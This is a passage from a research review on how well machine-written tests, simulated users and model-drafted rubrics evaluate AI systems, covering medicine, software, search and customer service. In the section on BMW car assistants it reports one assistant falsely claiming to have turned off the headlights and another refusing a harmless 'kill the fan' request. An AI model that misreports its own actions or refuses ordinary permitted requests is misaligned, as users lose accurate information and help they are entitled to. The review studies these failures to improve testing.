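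Japanese physicians also accepted most of what a model wrote. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench, an international test of health advice, to Japan's medicines, guidelines and health services. Specialists adopted the model's draft for 80.7% of the scoring criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. For most of the rest, they kept a plain translation. The model had the considerable advantage of starting from criteria written by physicians.

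Software engineers reject many tests that have already run successfully. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), each generated test had caught a bug that the system had planted in a copy of the program. Engineers still rejected 51 of 191 tests, or 27%, often because the tests checked only trivial code or used an unsuitable style. The WhatsApp team rejected 44% and the Messenger team 10%, a difference that the paper suggests may be due to team culture.

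Running a test also cannot establish what a program is supposed to do. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, generated tests that passed on the existing code but failed on a proposed change. They contacted engineers about 41 such failures and asked whether the new behaviour was intentional. Only 8 were real bugs, although 4 of those would have caused serious failures. In the other cases, the tests had correctly detected a difference in behaviour, but that difference was not evidence of a fault.

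| Study | Main check before expert review | Items reviewed | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, German law | A model confirmed that the amendment was substantive | 697 | 55% |
| Chandak and colleagues, medical dilemmas | Model feedback and rules about the value labels | 110 | 55% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, mathematics | A model approved the question three times in a row | 83 | About 43% |
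| *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, software | The test ran and caught a planted bug | 191 | 27% |
| *LG-Bench*, life sciences | A committee of models screened the questions | 4,153 | 10% |
| Erfanian and colleagues, code | Both completions ran with the expected result | 1,957 | 0.3% |

These percentages come from different generators, so they can't be used to rank subjects by how well models write tests for them. The choice of generator alone can have a large effect. When seven models wrote epilepsy questions to the same 60 specifications, the share with a correct answer key ranged from 62% to 98%. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, automated judges rated 46% to 95% of generated medical questions valid, depending on the generator.

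A good automated judge earlier in the process also lowers the rejection rate in the final review, even though it doesn't run anything. In *ChemExplain* (2026), such a judge rejected 84 chemistry questions, mostly because people could answer them without looking at the chemical structure in the picture. Experts who didn't know the judge's decisions gave 60 of these an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, compared with 4.53 for questions the judge had accepted.

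Finally, the reviewers applied different standards. The Vietnamese teachers judged whether a question was ready for an exam, while the code reviewers mainly confirmed that the labels were correct and the false completion was not too obvious. A mechanical check probably reduces rejections by removing the faults it can detect, but none of these studies isolated its effect by having the same experts review similar tests, some checked and some not.

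### What wrong answer keys do to a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions and 20 of the answer keys are wrong. A system that is right 90% of the time will earn about 72 points on the 80 questions with correct keys (0.9 × 80). On the other 20, it earns a point only when it gives the same wrong answer as the key. It will give about two wrong answers there, so its total will be between about 72 and 74. If the pass threshold is 80%, the system fails, although it would have passed if all the keys were correct.

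Wrong answer keys can also put systems in the wrong order. A perfect system would score 80 on this test. A system that shares the generator's misconceptions would score 100 if it answered the 80 sound questions correctly and repeated the generator's mistakes on the other 20, even though only 80% of its answers would be right. This is a particular danger when the generator and the system under test belong to the same family of models.

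An error rate of 20% in the answer keys is plausible for questions that no expert has corrected. In Li and colleagues' study, 69 of the 420 keys were wrong, or about 16%. The least accurate model wrote 23 wrong keys out of 60, so a system that answered all of its questions correctly would score only about 62%.

Experts will find many of these errors, but not all. One of the Vietnamese questions asks for the equation of a plane. The answer key gives option A, 5*x* − 2*y* − 3*z* = 0, but option C, −5*x* + 2*y* + 3*z* = 0, describes the same plane, since multiplying one equation by −1 gives the other. Both reviewers rated the question mathematically correct. They failed it because of how it presented the solution, so a better-presented version might have reached an exam.

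### What curation cannot do

Reviewers see the tests that a generator wrote but not the situations it left out. They can easily miss even repetition when they read one question at a time. Prior and colleagues discovered only afterwards that 39 of their 312 accepted questions were duplicates that tested the same amendment with a different story.

Experts also often have more material than they can read. Besides the 177 medical dilemmas that physicians never reached, experts did not check about 6,400 of the 10,200 questions in the final version of *LG-Bench*. When Meta tried an earlier test generator, engineers never reviewed 61 of the 280 code changes it submitted, according to *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024).

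The draft may influence those who do review it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. In the main experiment, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority of the unaided workers. Among workers who saw the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%.

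The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, so its score was higher because the second group's labels were closer to those answers.

Those workers were not specialists, and their task often had several plausible answers. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether domain experts would be more willing to disagree with a model. No known comparable experiment has studied experts reviewing generated test cases, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

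The rejection rates are only indirect evidence of whether experts judge the tests independently. The physicians who rejected 60 of 110 cases and rewrote much of the rest were clearly not approving whatever they saw. High acceptance is harder to interpret. The Japanese specialists may have adopted four-fifths of the model's drafts because the drafts were good, or partly because a draft was already there.

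Hisada and colleagues recognised this risk and had two other physicians review each criterion without knowing who or what had written it. At least one reviewer flagged a problem in 5.0% of the adopted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites. This suggests the drafts were reasonably good, although there were only 45 rewrites to compare them with. The reviewers were also reading finished criteria, so they could have been anchored too.

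One precaution is to ask experts for their own answer first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making an initial judgment. They could still benefit from the model, which found some labels people had overlooked. A physician reviewing a generated case could similarly write down the right response before seeing the answer key. The physiotherapists in the Indian chatbot test did something similar. Approving a draft instead may not save time, since the crowdworkers who started with a model's suggestions did not finish any faster.

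## What do machine-written tests miss?

Machine-written tests can miss a failure because the generator never wrote the situation that causes it, and expert review can't make up for that omission. A model playing the user may also behave unlike real users, so that a conversation goes better in the test than it would in practice. And a test can run without errors but check the wrong thing.

### Searches that few people would type

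The Danish National Encyclopedia has an AI system that answers questions using about 240,000 articles. A program searches for relevant articles, and a language model writes an answer from them. If the search finds nothing, the system declines to answer. Before the search, a language model can optionally expand the query or write an imaginary answer to search with. Writing an imaginary answer raised the total response time from 37 to 96 seconds, so it matters how often this step is necessary.

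In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared 1,000 queries from the encyclopedia's logs with 3,000 written by language models. Judging by the model-written queries, over 90% of searches needed the extra step. Only 27.8% of the real queries did, because an ordinary search already found sources for the rest.

The real queries averaged seven words, and half had five or fewer. People typically named a topic, such as "human anatomy", which a keyword search can easily match to an article. The models wrote their queries from article text. One query called for a yes or no answer, with a short reason, on whether Impressionism differed fundamentally from earlier European styles of painting. The models' queries averaged 10 to 20 words and used a wider vocabulary, so they shared fewer words with the article that held the answer. They were still unrealistic after a model rewrote them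 as keywords.

The two percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because they seem to use different criteria. A real query counted as needing the extra step if the ordinary search found nothing. By that criterion, the published figures imply that roughly 40% of the model-written keyword queries needed it, not 90%. The artificial queries were still misleading, because they made the ordinary search look worse and the extra step look better. With the extra step, the system found sources for 93 to 95% of artificial queries but at most 86.4% of real ones.

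### Patients who leave out the important fact

Tests of medical AI can also leave out how patients first describe their symptoms. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that most evaluations start after someone has stated the clinical problem clearly. A real patient might write only "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In their test case, this patient later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin shot, abdominal pain and abnormal breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal without urgent treatment.

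Physicians wrote four cases of this kind, and the team tried each on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. When the team instructed the models to ask the most important questions first, the early home-care advice disappeared, but only one model asked about illness or medicines in its first reply.

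This was a small demonstration, with one run per model and cases chosen to illustrate the problem. Clinicians write many of the tidy cases in existing tests, so the weakness isn't unique to machines. But a generator that imitates published cases will probably copy their tidiness.

How a test releases information also matters. If a script makes the patient mention diabetes in the third message, the model learns about it whether or not it asked. So for two of the cases, Hua and colleagues added conversations in which a simulated patient answered only the questions the model asked.

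Results can differ greatly depending on whether a model receives a complete case or a person describes it in conversation. Hua and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford. Language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. These figures don't show where the conversations went wrong. A participant might have left out a symptom, or might have received the right suggestion and not recognised it. An evaluation without people would have produced only the 94.9% figure.

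### Customers who are easy to help

Simulated users are supposed to solve this problem by turning a written case into a conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated users resemble people. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers and can change bookings or orders. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent.

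The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score, up to 77.8%. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. A simulated customer might begin with a full name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a person might only ask for help with a return. People also complained when the agent was unhelpful, while simulators tended to suggest politely trying something else. With simulators, the agent therefore had less need to ask for missing details or deal with an annoyed customer, which helps to explain the higher scores.

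In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour outside customer service. They took about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, on subjects from nutrition to job applications, and gave the same tasks to seven simulators. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, wrote at least 418. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves and give more positive feedback.

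Giving GPT-5.2 a more detailed persona made it less realistic in some respects. It wrote 2,102 words per conversation with a persona suited to the task, compared with 659 when told only to act as a human user, and the persona widened the gap between the personal details it disclosed and those real users disclosed. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. A simulator trained on real users' messages came closest to people on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, although its training data included one of the collections used for the comparison.

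Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. Their participants were acting out a customer's request, with no refund of their own at stake. But there are signs of the same problem in medicine. According to *PSI-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of simulated patients with depression, such patients can be too cooperative and improve too quickly, which raises the score of the counselling system under test.

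Clinicians can judge whether a simulated patient seems realistic, but they need something to compare it with. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation for mental health chatbots, points out that the conversations clinicians know best are probably therapy sessions, and that people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. Earlier conversations with the same service are a better standard, and the local experts in Mittal and colleagues' project used them to check personas.

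### Which users does a simulator represent?

Simulators do not make every task easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 of the shopping tasks from τ-bench into six levels by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do the tasks with the same agent.

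On tasks the agent had never completed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with the Americans. Some of this mismatch is probably due to chance, because the agent may fail all five attempts at a task it can sometimes complete. But averages can hide such errors. Across all six levels of simulator success, the agent's average success rates were fairly close, at 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with the Americans.

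To stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with the simulator, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the tasks people completed. The error was 15.1 percentage points for all American participants, 11.7 for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the last group. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for the Standard American English group. A simulator that represents one group of customers reasonably well can therefore be unreliable for predicting how well a service will work for another.

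The choice of simulator also affects the score. The same agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer, so a team could raise its published score by switching simulators, without improving its product.

### Do simulated users object at the right moment?

Newer simulators are not always agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which an assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. Simulators then wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with what the real user had written. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back more often than real users overall, but for a different reason:

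| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreed with the user, incorrectly | 24% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user, correctly | 7% | 16% |
| Agreed with the user, incorrectly | 12% | 58% |

Real users objected mostly because the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna objected mostly because the assistant was wrong, even when this meant arguing against the belief of the person it was playing. In one conversation, the assistant accepted a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna explained the mistake.

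This matters for failures like the one in the ear infection case, where the mother objected to correct advice. A simulator like Luna would put much more pressure on a chatbot that should change its answer than on one that should keep it. Mittal and colleagues reduced this risk by writing the objections into their scenarios instead of relying on the simulator to raise them.

Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to disagreement more like people do, but all three pushed back too often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after half of the disagreements. The results also depend on automated judges, which decided what counted as pushback and whether the assistant was right. Huang had not planned the correctness analysis in advance, and the main judge was from the same model family as Luna. Testers should therefore check how the simulator they use reacts to disagreement.

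### Tests that run but check too little

Researchers can list many of the inputs that a test of ordinary software should try, but they can't easily list everything a patient might say. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) listed such inputs for 895 complex functions (self-contained pieces of code) in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*. Four language models, each prompted in four ways, wrote 14,320 tests.

For each input, the researchers listed values that often cause trouble, such as zero, a negative number or nothing at all. They measured the share of these values that a test tried, then averaged the shares over the inputs. Suppose a function calculates a dose from a patient's weight and a list of allergies. A test should try a zero weight, a negative weight, an empty list and a missing list. A test that uses 70 kilograms and a penicillin allergy tries none of the four. Adding a case with an empty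 list raises the score to (0/2 + 1/2) / 2, or 0.25. With or without that case, the test might run nearly every line, so the usual measure of code coverage could make it look thorough.

Among the tests that ran successfully, the models tried a missing value in 34.8% of the cases where it applied, an empty one in 38.8% and a negative one in 23.8%. They tried "true" and "false" over 93% of the time. Code for handling errors scored 0.10 out of 1. Software engineers call this preference for normal inputs "happy-path bias". People who write tests have it too, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, so replacing the model with a programmer would not necessarily remove it.

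Some tests also had a wrong oracle, meaning they expected the wrong result. These made up 623 (15.6%) of the 3,991 outputs that the researchers had to exclude, and about 4% of everything the models wrote. The study assumed that the existing code was correct, which is reasonable when the aim is to detect later changes. If the code had a bug, though, a test counted as wrong might have expected the correct result.

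In conversations, even an accurate check can measure something different from what users care about. τ-bench passes an agent if the database ends up in the expected state. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered a third of the passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the failed ones successful. This doesn't prove the automatic check wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may wrongly believe that an order has changed. Someone has to decide whether the database state or the customer's judgment determines if a conversation failed.

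The required answer format can also affect test results, even when clinicians wrote the cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies in their test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated parts of that work with other models, using both the original constrained format and ordinary patient messages. On a single case, changing only the output format could raise a model's accuracy from 0% to 100%. Allowing free replies did not remove the problem, because much of their apparent weakness arose when a person or program had to convert the prose into one of a few urgency levels.

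### Failures that automated search does find

A language model need not write all its tests in advance. It can look at where a system has just failed and choose the next question accordingly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, built a program that starts from questions in existing benchmarks and either moves to a new topic or tries variations on a promising question. To choose which earlier question to build on, it gives each one a score:

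score = *p* + β √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here, *p* is the share of follow-ups to that question that caused a failure, *n* is the number of follow-ups so far, and *N* is the same count for the question it came from. The second term favours questions that the program has explored little, and β sets how strongly. Without that term, the program might keep producing versions of the first weakness it found. The generator can run code and search the web to establish the right answer.

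The researchers grouped failures that seemed to share a cause. For each of four models, failures from fixed benchmarks fell into 2 to 6 groups, while those from ProbeLLM fell into 10 to 19. The difference was not simply due to ProbeLLM collecting more failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, each method had about 240 grouped failures, but the benchmark failures fell into 4 groups and ProbeLLM's into 19. Relatively few groups contained failures from both the benchmarks and ProbeLLM.

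More groups do not necessarily mean more important failures, since a program formed the groups and another model described them. The program is also designed to find weaknesses, so the high error rates it produces don't measure how often a model will fail in normal use. And it is limited to questions with answers it can verify, which often excludes questions like whether a worried mother can safely wait until morning.

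Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, searched for failures in car assistants. Some of the researchers work for BMW, which supplied two of the systems. Their program combines features of a request, such as the type of restaurant, the driver's tone and spelling mistakes, and a language model turns each combination into a sentence. The program then recombines the requests that came closest to causing a failure. One version also rewards requests for being unlike earlier failures. On an open-source navigation assistant, the results were:

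| Method | Average failures found | Groups of failures covered |
|---|---|---|
| Search for failures only | 136 | 75% |
| Search for failures and variety | 91 | 86% |
| Random combinations | 50 | 82% |

The method that found the most failures covered the fewest kinds of failure, while random combinations found a surprisingly wide variety. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how much a search has explored.

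The team showed a company expert the groups of failures from BMW's own assistant for windows, lights and heating. The expert, who had seven years' experience developing and testing such systems, read 20 tests from each group and considered all the failure types realistic, but recommended merging related groups, which reduced the number of groups to six. In one failure, the assistant refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it interpreted the slang as a threat. In another, it reported turning off the headlights when it had not.

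This is good evidence that machine-written tests can reveal believable faults, although it is the opinion of one person from the company that took part. It also shows why reading the tests matters. In the example of an assistant doing something unrequested, a driver asks only about the temperature, climate control and seat heating, but the assistant closes the windows and reports that the headlights are off. Elsewhere, the paper includes the same request and reply with one more sentence from the driver: "The windows are all wide open, and the headlights are blaring". Many people would take that as a request to do something about both. If the two examples come from the same conversation, closing the windows was arguably the right response.

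### What experts and real users add

Neither project asked specialists to try to provoke failures themselves, a practice known as red teaming, so we can't tell from the results whether experts would have found the same faults or more serious ones. The results do show that machines are good at testing many variations. Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests, and few people would have the patience to try so many combinations of slang, spelling mistakes and heating settings.

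An expert is more useful when one missing fact changes the right answer. A physician knows that vomiting means something different in a patient who has skipped insulin, and can write a case in which the patient doesn't think to mention skipping it. Experts also set the limits of an automated search. BMW helped choose the nine vehicle functions in the test, so the search could not have found a fault in any other function.

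Experts and generators both tend to write neater messages than real users, who send everything from five-word searches to angry replies. But real conversations can't replace tests written by experts and generators, because a rare emergency may not appear in a service's records until someone has already received bad advice. The records also provide little information about people who have not yet used the service.

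Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and difficult ones from each field. If the systems rank differently with people, the developers should not rely on the simulated ranking. A health service would also need patients who speak its users' languages and dialects to take part in the repeat tests, and clinicians to choose which emergencies the smaller set must include.

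## Should the criteria come from experts or from models?

Even a well-chosen set of situations needs criteria for judging the system's replies. Writing the criteria before grading lets everyone know the standard in advance, but people often discover what they want from a system only by reading what it produces. Language models can also now draft criteria in seconds. This makes it less obvious who should write the criteria, and when.

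### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) tested EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automated checks for a language model's outputs. Nine practitioners experienced in building software on language models used it to evaluate a model's outputs on a simple task. The model had to identify up to three well-known people, companies or other entities in each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

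GPT-4 suggested criteria, which participants could edit, delete or add to. It then wrote several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an automated judge. Meanwhile, participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks whose results best matched those marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Some participants added criteria when they found unexpected mistakes. Some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two initially failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another wondered whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues called this behaviour criteria drift.

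Criteria drift is a problem for any test that fixes its criteria before grading starts. For example, an output that lists two proper nouns and one common noun fails under the participants' first rule but passes under their second. If a grader changes the rule halfway through a batch, the final failure rate mixes two standards. Sticking to the old rule causes problems too. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

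Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if they had more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs, and a new version of a system will produce different outputs. They compare graders with courts, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving.

Some of this drift is simply learning, as when someone notices a new kind of mistake. The proper noun example is more worrying, because the participants relaxed their standard to suit what the model produced. That does little harm in a list of names from tweets, but a clinician who has read thirty replies recommending a clinic visit "soon" might start to accept that advice for a child with suspected meningitis.

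The researchers also tested whether it helps to have people involved in choosing the criteria. For product descriptions, four checks based on human-chosen criteria caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic tool caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical calls, both sets caught a third of the bad outputs. The researchers chose the human criteria themselves and two of them graded the outputs, which made the checks more likely to match the grades. None of the nine participants was a domain expert judging work in their own profession.

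### What experts, lay users and models notice

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, collected criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had consulted a dietitian or had help with their studies, and five language models. Each received three requests to a chatbot, on subjects such as breakfast cereal or a student's mistake in algebra. They first wrote criteria from the request alone, then read three answers and revised or added to their list.

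For the cereal request, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted a list of every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A criterion from GPT-4o required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which a detailed but wrong assessment could satisfy.

The groups also differed in what they left out. These are the average numbers of criteria on four subjects in the nutrition tasks, before and after seeing the answers:

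| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Safety of a diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Being easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

No model wrote a criterion about follow-up questions. Hua and colleagues found the same weakness when models gave vomiting patients advice before asking about diabetes. If a chatbot doesn't ask a necessary question and the rubric doesn't require it, the test won't detect the omission.

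Reading the answers helped the experts find errors. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, so the dietitian added a criterion excluding them. The models did not flag those diets. The models' criteria sometimes conflicted with the experts'. One model's criterion required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the answer to avoid that term. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion required the next steps as well. In both cases, the experts were judging how much a patient or student could use, and the facts were not in dispute.

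But the answers also influenced what people considered important. All three groups wrote criteria about features they had just seen, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real improvement and how much is adapting to three particular answers. They did not test whether anyone's criteria led to more accurate grades, so they can't tell.

In one proposed workflow, experts first write criteria from the request alone, while a model drafts basic checks that the answer covers the request and helps people reword vague criteria. Lay users then add criteria about clarity during usability testing. If there is enough money, the experts return to read the answers slowly and comment on errors and omissions. Some criteria can be left broad on purpose to mark points that people need to discuss.

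Nobody has tested this workflow in practice. The models date from 2024 and received only minimal instructions, so newer ones might write better criteria. The proposal seems to conflict with EvalGen, where one participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. The two are compatible if experts keep a copy of their original criteria, so that anyone can see which standards changed after the experts read the answers.

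### How much difference do human-written criteria make?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how a judge's accuracy changes when only the source of the rubric changes. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, each pair answering one instruction, and records which response people preferred. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from each instruction, without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their lists.

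DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the preferred response 38.8% of the time without a rubric, 57.8% with its own rubric and 84.9% with the human rubric. Across seven judge models, using the human rubric instead of the model's own raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average gain as 27%, but the original figures are in percentage points. DeepSeek's gain of 27.1 points is a relative increase of 47%.

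The rubrics had a similar effect on human graders. On a sample of 100 pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans, but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. So replacing an automated judge with a person would not have solved the problem.

One instruction asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed a response that assumed 3% and failed one that asked for the rate. On safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones. On one of these questions, the model's criteria rewarded carrying out a request that the human rubric required the response to refuse.

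Depending on the method, model-written rubrics included 26% to 54% of the human criteria. More than half of the models' own criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a person can also overlook a useful criterion. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

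A poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on another benchmark in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

These results are more direct evidence for human-written criteria than for expert-written ones. Practitioners and doctoral candidates in computing and related fields wrote RubricBench's criteria, and many of the tasks were ordinary chat or coding. The size of the gap also depends on the difficult pairs of responses, and choosing the better response in a pair is a different decision from judging that a response fails. But *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medicine, where models captured some of the general intent of human-written health rubrics but not their detailed clinical criteria. Showing the models examples of human-written rubrics helped modestly.

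A more elaborate method has not closed the gap either. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write five draft rubrics, which an automated judge applies to responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Each criterion then receives a score:

*e* = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate

The program keeps the draft with the highest average *e*, adds criteria to fill gaps, and deletes any with a score below −0.10. On RubricBench, the finished rubrics identified the preferred response in 59.8% of the pairs with clearly different scores. On four other benchmarks, their rankings correlated with those from expert rubrics at an average of 0.43, where 1 means the same order.

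This method assumes that the stronger model is better in every way that matters. Suppose a newer chatbot agrees with a worried parent more readily than an older one does. It will fail the criterion "keeps urging immediate care" more often, so the program will delete that criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the results. They also found faults in expert work, and left out the chemistry part of one benchmark because its criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

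### Rubrics for 823 medical encounters

Model-written rubrics did better in a study of medical notes. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested Hyperscribe, a program that turns recorded medical appointments into entries in a patient's record. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study and employs or contracts four of its authors.

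The test covered 823 cases, 736 of them from real appointments. For each case, two clinicians separately read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different configurations of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, starting from either a blank page or a pre-filled draft. An automated judge scored the best and worst notes three times under each rubric. A rubric qualified only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

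OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric per case from the transcript, history and existing record, without access to the notes the rubric would be used to grade. These rubrics did not have to pass the same check. They cost about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's.

The automated judge then applied all three rubrics to ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. Shah and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau. Ten notes form 45 pairs, so if there are no ties:

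τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 45

If two rubrics put 35 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, tau is 25/45, or about 0.56. The median results were:

| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
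| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less well than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. From version 5, which used newer underlying models, o3's rubrics matched or exceeded that level of agreement. All the figures compare rankings that a machine produced from the rubrics. The clinicians did not rank these sets of ten notes themselves.

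### Did the model's rubrics improve?

The later scores were bunched near the top, which could explain much of the change. In the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. When ten notes are all nearly perfect, one minor criterion can change their order, so even two good rubrics will often rank them differently.

The averages across versions are consistent with this. Tau between the clinicians' rubrics fell from about 0.53 in the first four versions to 0.41 in the last three, while tau between the clinicians' rubrics and o3's rose from 0.38 to 0.44. About two-thirds of the change in the gap therefore came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other.

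Shah and colleagues accept that bunching played a part, but argue that it should have lowered both figures. They conclude that the model's rubrics also improved. The first point is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't fit their method. The notes changed across the seven versions, but the rubrics must have stayed the same, because o3 wrote only one for each of the 823 cases.

Criteria drift is another possible explanation. The clinicians wrote their criteria after reading and comparing notes, so they may have focused on the faults they saw there. If those notes resembled the early versions, two clinicians' rubrics would agree well on those versions and less well on later ones without the same faults. This would have affected o3's criteria less, because o3 had not seen any of the notes. The study does not test this explanation, but the researchers could do so by comparing early and late cases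 with equally spread-out scores. If the clinicians' rubrics still agreed less on the late cases, bunched scores would not be the reason.

The check on the clinicians' rubrics may also have encouraged narrow criteria, since it required a clear difference between the best and worst notes even when both were good. One clinician described the task as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

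Rubrics that rank notes similarly can also disagree about which ones pass. Suppose a clinician's rubric and a model's rubric rank ten notes identically, but the best note scores 70% on the clinician's and 95% on the model's. If the pass threshold is 80%, every note fails on the clinician's rubric and at least one passes on the model's.

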